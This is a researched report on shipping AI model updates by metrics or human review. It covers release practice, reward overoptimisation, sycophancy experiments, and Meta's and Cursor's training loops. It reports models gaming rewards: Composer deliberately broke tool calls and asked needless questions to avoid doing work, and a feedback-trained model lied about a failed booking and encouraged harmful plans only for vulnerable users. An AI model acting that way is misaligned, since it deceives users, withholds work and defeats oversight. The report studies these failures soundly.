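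A later survey of 700 engineers and managers had similar results (Harness, 2026). Among those who used AI coding tools several times a day, 45% released code at least daily, compared with 15% of weekly users. But the heaviest users also reported taking longer to recover from incidents, an average of 7.6 hours compared with 6.3. Harness sells software for managing releases, so it has an interest in concluding that companies need better release systems. Its survey also has the same weaknesses as DORA's.

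### Continuous deployment at Facebook and OANDA

Company records avoid some of these problems. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) examines two firms that released small software changes as soon as developers had finished testing them. Facebook had thousands of engineers by the end of the study, while OANDA had about 80 developers and ran a currency-trading system that handled many billions of dollars a day. Some of the authors worked at the two companies.

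Both firms automated testing, installation and rollback, and built tools to monitor new releases. Neither had a separate testing department, and developers decided when their own code was ready. But people still reviewed the code, and a team of release engineers could reject an update. They judged each update's risk partly by its complexity and partly by its developers' track records, and ran extra tests on the ones that worried them.

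The companies also staged their releases. Facebook's employees and some outside users first tried new software on a live test version of the site. OANDA used a trading system where real customers traded with virtual money. A company might then give an update to 1% of its customers and increase the share as it grew more confident. The process still involved human judgement, even at Facebook, which people often cite as an example of moving fast.

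Between 2008 and 2014, Facebook's engineering staff grew about twentyfold and its code about fiftyfold. Savor and colleagues compared the number of releases each month with the failures employees had logged. According to their trend lines, an additional 10,000 releases in a month was associated with about 4 more critical failures, 13 more medium-priority failures and 61 more low-priority failures. They describe the number of critical failures as almost constant, which means the rate per release fell as the number of releases grew.

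In the same records, however, output per developer surged from early 2009 to mid-2010 and urgent fixes became more common. Facebook then improved quality at the expense of some productivity. A company can be fast and fairly reliable over six years and still face a trade-off when it speeds up further. Savor and colleagues do not claim that continuous deployment caused the good results, and we can't tell from two successful companies how often the method fails elsewhere.

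OANDA updated its trading software continuously, but also supplied it to several large banks that did not allow continuous updates. Each release to a bank contained thousands of changes, so when something broke, engineers had trouble finding the cause. They had also moved on to newer versions and resented repairing old code. Bugs that annoyed the banks' customers went unfixed for months. This is good evidence that large, infrequent releases cause problems of their own, although OANDA kept no failure database that could be used to compare failure rates.

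OANDA's worst failure happened after several years of successful continuous deployment, when a bug cost the company a significant amount of money within seconds. Its automated tests had caught the bug, but people ignored the result because the tests raised so many false alarms. Senior managers wanted more approvals and a traditional testing department. The engineers persuaded them to improve the tests instead and to use the results when deciding whether to release. Staged release and rapid metric-driven deployment could both fail in this way if people stop paying attention to accurate warnings.

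*Continuous Deployment to Millions of Users 40 Times a Day* (Gorven, 2016) also lists good monitoring, fast rollback and ways to stop the automation among the things a company needs before releasing this often. Savor and colleagues warn that even with these safeguards, small increases in computing costs can add up across releases, much as small losses of quality do.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

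CrowdStrike, a security company, used staged releases and automated checks, but not both for every kind of update. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. New versions of the program itself were released in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Files that defined what the program should look for went to everyone at once, because attackers change their methods quickly and CrowdStrike wanted to keep up.

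At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out one of these files to gather information about possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes this as part of regular operations. The file made more than 8 million Windows machines crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

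The fault originated in a template that CrowdStrike had introduced earlier that year to detect attacks through named pipes, a channel that Windows programs use to exchange data. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the central problem was that the template had 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. An automated validator checked each new file against the template's 21 inputs, so it did not detect the mismatch.

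The mismatch did no harm for months because the earlier files accepted any value for the last input, so the program never had to read it. One of the July files required a specific value, so the program tried to read a 21st input that did not exist. This read went outside the memory the program was allowed to use and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed before they could download the correction, and people had to repair them by hand. About 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company added checks on the number of inputs and on memory access, expanded its tests, and began releasing this kind of file in stages. It also gave customers more control over when they received these files.

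The CrowdStrike case strongly supports gradual release. If one in a thousand of the affected machines had received the file first, about 8,000 would have crashed, and the company would probably have known within minutes. The case gives much less support to qualitative review, because the fault lay in how the program would read the file, and a person who opened it would have had little reason to suspect it. The validator had also passed earlier files that worked, which made the company more confident in it even though it had never tested the dangerous condition.

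### Approving medical device changes in advance

Medical regulators can use human judgement without reviewing every update from scratch. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software that the manufacturer expects to retrain. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make specified changes later without another submission.

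Under FDA guidance, such a plan should list the modifications the manufacturer intends to make and describe how it will develop, test and release each one, including the results a new version must achieve. The plan should also assess the benefits and risks, including how the modifications might affect one another. The FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer makes any of the changes.

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner, provided that the program still identifies at least a set share of strokes and wrongly flags no more than a set share of healthy patients. If a retrained version fails either requirement, the company can't release it under the plan. The company would need a new submission to add tumour detection, because the plan covers only stroke detection.

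The later releases look a lot like metric-driven deployment, but people outside the company have already examined the tests, the limits and the kinds of change they cover. This outside review also makes it harder for a manufacturer to relax a limit when a promising version narrowly fails. If the limits stay fixed, small losses on the measures in the plan can't accumulate indefinitely.

Such a plan depends on how well it describes what might go wrong. A stroke detector has one main job, and doctors can eventually establish whether a patient had a stroke. A chatbot answers questions about law, homework and grief, often with no agreed correct answer, so a plan for it would leave out many more of the possible failures.

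### Crashes and bad behaviour

Each of these industries relies on someone or something to recognise a failure. DORA asks about releases that degrade service and need repair, Facebook counted problems that its employees noticed and logged, and CrowdStrike's customers noticed the failure because their computers would not start. A chatbot that begins to flatter people still seems to work, so its release would count as a success by DORA's definition until someone decided that flattery was a fault. The developer could therefore score well on all five measures while making its product worse.

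This limits how far software experience can inform the argument about reviewers. Years of low failure rates show that automated checks work well for faults the company can recognise. They are weak evidence about behavioural faults, which the company may never have recorded. A canary release would have caught CrowdStrike's faulty update because a crash is obvious on the first affected machine, but flattery can go unnoticed however many users receive the update.

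The advice to make small changes applies only partly to language models. In ordinary software, small changes work best when engineers have divided the program into parts that barely depend on one another. Savor and colleagues recommend this structure, and DORA reports that at Adidas, teams with loosely connected systems gained 20% to 30% in productivity from AI tools, while teams tied to a central business system gained little or nothing. A language model has no comparable divisions, since the same weights produce every answer. Even one added line in a system prompt may have a large effect. Releasing one change at a time still helps, because the developer knows which change to remove if behaviour gets worse.

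The software practice of fast rollback also works well for AI models that run on the developer's own servers. A chatbot developer can usually return everyone to the old model within a day, whereas CrowdStrike had to deal with millions of broken machines in its customers' offices, and even Facebook was still releasing its phone apps only once a week in 2017 (InfoQ, 2017). Deciding to roll back is harder. A crash clearly justifies it, but after a complaint that the model has become too agreeable, the developer may spend a week debating whether it has, while people keep using it.

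Agreeing limits in advance is useful for the same reason. It forces the developer to say what would count as failure before it has spent money on a candidate and announced a launch date. The limits can cover human judgement as well as metrics. For example, a company could decide beforehand that if two experienced reviewers independently report the same unwelcome habit, the release stops until someone has tested for it. OANDA made a similar commitment after its expensive failure by requiring people to take test results into account before releasing.

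Facebook had employees use new software before the public did, which may be the most useful precedent for qualitative review. Employees could find problems that nobody had written a test for, and the company could still release daily. But almost anyone who presses a broken button will notice that it is broken, whereas an employee who asks a chatbot for help with code may never see how it responds to someone who is lonely or considering a bad investment. A developer that copies the practice therefore has to choose testers who will also use the model in those ways.

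## Experiments on optimising for user approval

A developer that doubts whether its own testers will notice flattery could rely on its users instead. Chatbot companies already collect plenty of user ratings and usage records at little cost, which makes this data well suited to metric-driven deployment. OpenAI has also used such ratings to train GPT‑4o. But approval is only a proxy for what users need, and Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

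### How a score can rise while quality falls

Random error exaggerates gains in a score, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus random error, and the two have equal variance. A candidate that scores two points above average is then expected to be only about one point better than average.

Quality can fall only if higher scores stop corresponding to better answers. For example, longer answers may tend to be better within the ordinary range of lengths, so a reward model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer) learns to score them higher. Training a language model to maximise that score then produces answers longer than any in the reward model's training data, and the extra words no longer help. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, think failures of this kind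 caused most of the decline they measured.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement because human ratings were too expensive for the experiment. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and they used the comparisons to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

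They measured how far training had moved the language model with the KL divergence, which compares its output probabilities with those of the starting model. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how fast further training erodes it. The gain peaks at d* = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd*. It falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, and beyond that the model is worse than when training began. Stopping too early loses less of the gain than going too far, since half the ideal distance still gives 85% of the best possible gain, while twice the distance gives 61%.

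The proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. Suppose a team trains each update one unit of d further against the same reward model and ships it whenever the proxy score improves. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the first eight updates all ship. The first three make the model better, but the next five make it worse, and the eighth leaves it below the original.

The team could collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model before each update. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if α and β stay the same and the distances add up, k such rounds raise the gain at distance d by βd log k. The peak gain is then k times as high and occurs at k times the distance. Larger reward models also delayed the decline. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help in their setting, because it had the same effect as stopping earlier.

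These results are from GPT‑3-era models, but later work supports the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and measures quality using GPT‑4's judgements. The same formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. The evidence for the rise and fall in quality is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact equation.

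Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the amount of preference data matters. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further training adds nothing and may do harm. Collecting more data raises the achievable gain very slowly. If the formula held exactly, doubling the gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons.

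Both experiments treat the large judge as correct by definition. If real users approve of the wrong things, collecting more of their ratings will only make the reward model better at predicting their mistaken approval.

### When engagement is a good guide

People also use things more than they want to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps without wanting to. If the host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, the problem gets worse.

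Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective one, whose preferences count as what the user really wants. The user looks at a series of items, such as videos. After each, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. An item is worth v on average while that lasts, and nothing afterwards. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability p, the impulsive self moves on to the next item without stopping to think, so p measures how "moreish" the content is. The expected benefit and the expected number of items in a visit are

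benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. The table gives an example with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Version of the product | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
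| Too moreish | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 28 |

Two of these versions have visits of 14 items, but one is worth 28 times as much to the user as the other. An A/B test that measured only visit length would show no difference between them. A team that kept making the product more moreish would see this metric improve steadily until users suddenly left.

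Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging version can differ from the most beneficial one for only two reasons. The engaging version may leave people wanting more, or it may hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. A long series of instructional videos does the second when one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads a simple answer over six messages would have the same fault.

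Engagement is still a good guide if no version is very moreish and all versions have about the same value per item. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, every version's value per item is within 0.1 of 3, and users stay for about five items with the best version. If engagement is maximised, the user then loses at most about 1.2 of a possible 10 units of benefit. These conditions seem more plausible for a file converter than for a companion chatbot.

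A developer can't observe p directly, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the product is probably valuable but too moreish. Asking people how long they had meant to stay would also help. Such surveys produce far less data than usage logs, so they may be most useful for showing when the logs can be trusted.

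The model assumes that people know, on reflection, what is good for them. This assumption is more plausible for endless scrolling than for flattery, because someone who receives bad but pleasing advice may still be glad of it after thinking it over.

### How people rate flattering answers

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found evidence that human preference data can favour answers that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. They also tested whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. This early work mostly concerned agreement on facts and opinions, which a developer can check against a known answer, whereas personal advice rarely has one.

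Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

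They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an answer that supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

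Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also said they were more likely to return to the source of those answers, by 13% in the live chat, though Cheng and colleagues did not observe whether anyone did. A developer that chose between these two chatbots on ratings would release the sycophantic one, which left people less willing to apologise.

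The comparison had no neutral chatbot, because in earlier trials people often took neutral answers as support. The results may therefore show that people dislike criticism, not that they want flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help separate these explanations. They tested GPT‑5.4-mini with system prompts that made it objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and without any such prompt. About 200 people discussed public policy with one of the four versions, and another 198 got help with two emails.

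| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy when the user kept objecting |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No added prompt | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary model. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary model. The versions did not differ significantly in how often participants changed their opinions or in the quality of their finished emails. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed differences smaller than about half a standard deviation.

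The extra flattery gained nothing here, which qualifies the worry that optimising for approval always makes models more flattering. The result also suggests a less discussed problem, that metric-driven deployment can preserve existing sycophancy even if it never adds any. If a developer had trained the ordinary model to keep to correct answers under pressure, a guardrail on user satisfaction might well have blocked the update.

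Some effects may take longer to appear than a typical A/B test lasts. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. One study randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, and followed them over time. As the title indicates, the negative effect was on participants' dealings with other people, which no chatbot company records.

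*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of warning label with no label. The labels changed what people thought of the AI, but its advice still influenced them. Warning users therefore seems to do little, so a developer can't make a sycophantic update safe to release by adding a label.

User complaints are also an unreliable warning sign. In the online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy covered by *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), only about 1.3% mentioned a loss of trust, and some users welcomed the validation.

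Expert reviewers may also enjoy being agreed with. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects held across personality types and levels of familiarity with AI, and participants often called the sycophantic answers "objective" or "fair". But the Reddit users who saw the fault in each dispute were judging a stranger's story. Reviewers may therefore judge a candidate model better by reading advice it gave to somebody else than by asking it about their own lives.

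### Training on approval

The danger is greater when a developer also trains the model on ratings, because training can produce ways of winning approval that nobody planned. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, starting with Llama‑3‑8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Williams and colleagues retrained the model on these ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

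Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.

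Most people seeking therapy would probably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else suitable advice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and in the 2% case the scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about success but left it steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

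The experiments by Williams and colleagues are strong evidence that training on ratings can produce targeted harm, but they don't show how often that happens in practice. The simulated users followed instructions about what to reward, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users give such ratings.

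The 2% case is difficult for either approach to release. An A/B test would show more thumbs-up, and a reviewer who talked to the model as a sensible adult would get reasonable answers. Reading real conversations would work better, since a random sample of 100 therapy conversations would have an 87% chance of including at least one from the vulnerable 2%. However, the reviewer would first have to find the therapy conversations, which may be a tiny part of all traffic.

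### A long-run metric at Google

Developers can still use behavioural data. Google's search advertising team had a similar problem, because short experiments could not show how people would respond to ads once they had got used to them. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) distinguish the effect of a change during an experiment from its effect once people have adapted. They studied "ads blindness", in which users become less inclined to click on ads, and "ads sightedness", in which users become more inclined to click on them.

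Showing more ads brings in more money at first. But the blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022) explains that the extra ads are usually worse, so people gradually look at ads less, click less and come back less often. If a change raises revenue by 2% immediately but people eventually click 3% less, revenue ends up about 1% lower, even though a short experiment would have shown a clear success.

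To measure what people learn from seeing more ads, a company can show extra ads to a randomly chosen group for several weeks, then show that group and a control group the same page. If the groups still click at different rates, the extra ads must have changed the first group's habits. Comparing the groups while their pages differ would mix this learned effect with the immediate effect of the extra ads.

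Such experiments are too slow to run for every change. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore set out to predict the long-term effect as well as measure it in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015). The general idea is to run slow experiments on a range of changes, learn which early measurements correlate with later changes in behaviour, and use those measurements to help judge new changes within days. According to the blog post, Google halved the number of ads on mobile devices because of this work. A metric-driven process can therefore account for long-term harm if somebody has run the slow experiments first.

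Such a prediction could fail for a new kind of change, so some companies also keep a long-term comparison group. In *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, Collis describes how Facebook keeps some users out of all its experiments to measure the combined effect of many changes. A chatbot developer could similarly keep some users on an old model, although they would miss any real improvements.

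Hohnhold and colleagues suggest that much of their method would work outside advertising. A chatbot developer could give two groups different models for a month, then switch both to the same model and compare how often each group checks the model's answers or follows bad advice.

Flattery is a harder problem than advertising. Google wanted revenue, which it could measure and which eventually fell when users grew tired of poor ads. People who get flattering advice may trust the model more and keep coming back, so even a year of data on return visits could favour the worse model. The developer would also need some evidence of how the advice turned out.

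### What each signal can support

Thumbs ratings show whether people liked an answer, which is useful for catching faults users can see, such as a rude tone or a reply in the wrong language. The experiments are a good reason not to rely on ratings alone to judge answers that give advice or disagree with the user. Training on the ratings is riskier still, because the developer can then no longer use them as an independent check on the model.

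Return visits are somewhat better evidence of benefit to users than long sessions, because people usually decide to come back when they are not in the middle of using the product. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, returning shows that people expect some benefit, though it can be close to zero. Google's experience supports tracking behaviour long enough for habits to change. The sycophancy experiments measured only people's intention to return, which was stronger for the flattering model.

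Measuring task completion may show things about a model that user ratings miss. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people rated the objective assistant lower, but a separate group who used it for emails produced work about as good as everyone else's. However, someone other than the user and the model has to confirm that the task is complete. In the booking experiment, the model reported that the ticket existed and the user believed that it did, so only the airline's records could have shown whether this was true.

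None of these experiments tested whether the edits people keep are a good sign of quality. The signal seems most promising in programming, where people can run the code before deciding whether to keep it. It is weaker for someone who can't judge the result, such as a tenant who accepts a chatbot's changes to a lease. The amount of editing is not enough by itself to show quality. Naveed and Fain found that people expanded their emails more with the objective assistant than with the mildly sycophantic one, but the finished emails were not significantly better.

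## Metric-driven updating in live products

Meta and Cursor have published detailed accounts of repeatedly improving a model with data from its users. Meta did this with chat characters used for company and entertainment, and Cursor with a coding model. Both accounts are the developers' own reports, with no independent check of the figures. Companies are also more likely to publish a programme that worked than one they abandoned, though both accounts describe failures as well as gains.

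### How Meta updated its chat characters

Meta lets people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024. The other eight followed from August 2024 to spring 2025, about a month apart on average.

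Meta started work on each version with users' conversations with earlier versions. It filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and adjusted the mix so that no character supplied more than 3% of the sample. Annotators read these conversations, or held their own chats with the characters, and chose the more engaging of two replies. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies.

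Meta trained reward models on the annotators' choices and had to retrain them often. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 picked the preferred reply in October's live chats 50% of the time, no better than chance. After retraining on the October data, it picked the preferred reply 64% of the time.

Meta then used the reward model to help train the chat model. For each prompt, Meta generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one as a training example if its score was high enough. It then applied reinforcement learning, again using the reward model's scores.

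Meta's offline checks of each candidate included standard benchmarks and automated measures of style, such as length and preachy tone. Meta also calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's. A win rate of 50% means no difference. Meta then ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% in the control group.

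Meta judged the test mainly by two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a person used the product, including people who never used it. Engagement depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used it at all. If Y is 1 when a person is active on a given day and 0 otherwise, and S is that person's total use over the week, then

breadth = average of Y over all people and days

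depth = (sum of S over all people) / (number of people with S > 0).

Depth can rise even if nobody uses the product more. Suppose 50 people send ten messages a week and another 50 send two, which gives a depth of six messages per person. If all the light users leave, depth rises to ten, although the total falls from 600 messages to 500. Breadth would fall sharply, so the two measures need to be read together.

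### The results, and version 12

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight public versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. The table compares each version's reward-model win rates with its results in the live test.

| Version | Win rate on user traffic | Win rate on internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
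| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

These figures are a little less favourable than the summary. Seven versions increased depth, but only six increased both depth and breadth, and only four had statistically significant gains in both. Some of the improvement came from new features. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which Nie and colleagues credit with a 1.7% gain in breadth, about equal to the version's total gain.

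If every gain had lasted and built on the one before, the eight updates together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. A one-week test can't show whether the gains lasted, because people may use a new feature heavily until they get bored with it. Overall engagement grew over the period, but Nie and colleagues say the model updates don't account for all of that growth. Keeping a group of users on an old version would have given a better estimate of the updates' effect.

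Version 12, from November 2024, was the clear failure. On conversations from ordinary users, the reward model scored it above version 11 in 70.7% of cases, the highest win rate of the series. On conversations from staff and contractors, the win rate was only 43.7%. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%, just enough to be statistically significant.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. This is the same overoptimisation seen in the laboratory experiments, except that here real users showed the score was wrong.

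They concluded from the episode that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally near 60%, and that a large gap between the user and internal win rates is a warning sign. Under this rule, a candidate can score too high to ship, which is unusual for a launch gate but makes sense if the developer has trained the candidate on the same score.

Meta's results support the warning about gaps between the two win rates better than they support the 65% limit. The gap was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. The 65% limit would also have flagged versions 11 and 14, two of the most successful updates. Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1%, and elsewhere they give the limit as 70%. A simpler rule would require a candidate to win at least half the time on both kinds of traffic. That would have stopped version 12 and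 also version 8, which produced no significant gain. But it is easy to find a rule that fits a single past failure, and none of these rules has been properly tested on later versions.

The A/B test worked well. It exposed a bad update within a week, while most users were still on the old version, and corrected a badly wrong reward model. But this worked only because version 12 made people use the product less. If the same training had produced a character that people used more but that left them worse off, it would have passed the test.

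### Safety reviews and user welfare

Meta used safety checks and human review alongside engagement metrics. Automated classifiers checked characters, model updates and live conversations for safety violations, and people reviewed characters whose safety was uncertain or that users had reported. Each model update had to pass an automated safety evaluation and a red-team review before release. Researchers and content specialists also talked to each version and gave feedback. Nie and colleagues do not describe any way for a reviewer to block an update that they thought had made a character clingy or flattering.

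The live tests did not measure user welfare, and none of the main offline measures covered whether people felt less lonely after a month or spent less time with friends. In 2024, engineers at the neighbourhood social network Nextdoor claimed that engagement tasks present no evaluation problem, because a company can simply measure engagement (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, *Large Language Models for Social Networks*). That claim is defensible for an email subject line, which is mainly meant to get the email opened, but much less so for a character that someone confides in every night.

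Some of Meta's style measures could work against users' interests. Nie and colleagues count it as progress that replies became less preachy and that the share with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8. These changes may well have been improvements, since few people like being lectured, but an automated judge that penalises moralising might also penalise a character for telling someone that a plan is unwise, and engagement figures would not reveal the mistake.

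Abilities that the updates don't target can also decline. On MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs, the model's score fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14, while engagement mostly rose. This decline, which built up over several releases, hardly matters for a companion character but would be a serious fault in a general assistant.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's editor has its own AI model, Composer, which edits files and runs commands for a programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., March 2026) describes a reinforcement learning (RL) process that can ship a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) as often as every five hours.

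The editor records how people respond to Composer's work. Cursor converts these responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, and runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If it finds no significant regression, it releases the checkpoint to users. Jackson and colleagues mention no human review at this point.

Updates are fast partly because feedback is most useful for training the version that produced it, and becomes a poorer guide as the model changes. Meta found a similar effect with prompts in one A/B test, where training on prompts from the latest version's conversations gave 10.6% more engagement depth than training on older ones.

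In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give sample sizes or margins of error, or say how long an edit had to survive to count. Effects of this size are easy to measure in a popular product. If half of all edits had persisted before, about 30,000 independent edits in each group would usually be enough to detect the improvement.

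A week-long test like Meta's can't check every checkpoint separately, because Cursor could ship 33 of them in that time at full speed. The evaluation suites therefore have to catch most faults before release. Undetected losses of 0.1% per checkpoint could add up to about 3% in a week.

Cursor had already used this approach for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is

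0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor used a more complicated version of this reward to train a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This works out to about 1% more accepted suggestions in total, with fewer bad ones for people to ignore. A higher acceptance rate alone would be less impressive, because a model could achieve it by making only obvious suggestions.

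### Two ways Composer avoided bad scores

An autocomplete tool should often suggest nothing. But a programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug wants it fixed, and Composer learned two ways to avoid a penalty by not doing the work.

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Under Tab's simplified rewards, a task with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15, which is worse than having the example discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not say how the company discovered the problem.

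Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the share of responses in which Composer edited code began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

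A human reviewer might easily have missed the unnecessary questions, because any one of them could seem like sensible caution. The falling editing rate, however, was obvious on a chart. In this case a simple metric was probably a better check than a day of hands-on use, and it worked because someone was tracking it separately from the reward.

### What real users can correct

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes cheating a bigger risk but harder for the model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get something done and will object. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it makes the model better by definition. That is true, but the dispute is over whether the reward does capture what users want.

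The broken tool calls only partly support the argument, because users' objections can restrain a model only if the developer records them and counts them correctly. Programmers presumably disliked the broken calls, but Cursor discarded the relevant examples, so this dislike did not affect training until the company changed the rule.

An update that users like can still lower a model's helpfulness and safety scores. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model to predict Love reactions, the heart emojis that users leave on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant. They then trained three versions of the assistant, varying only the weight given to this prediction. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight raised Love reactions by 9.7% and a larger weight raised them by 28%. In offline tests, helpfulness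 and safety scores fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell more at the larger weight.

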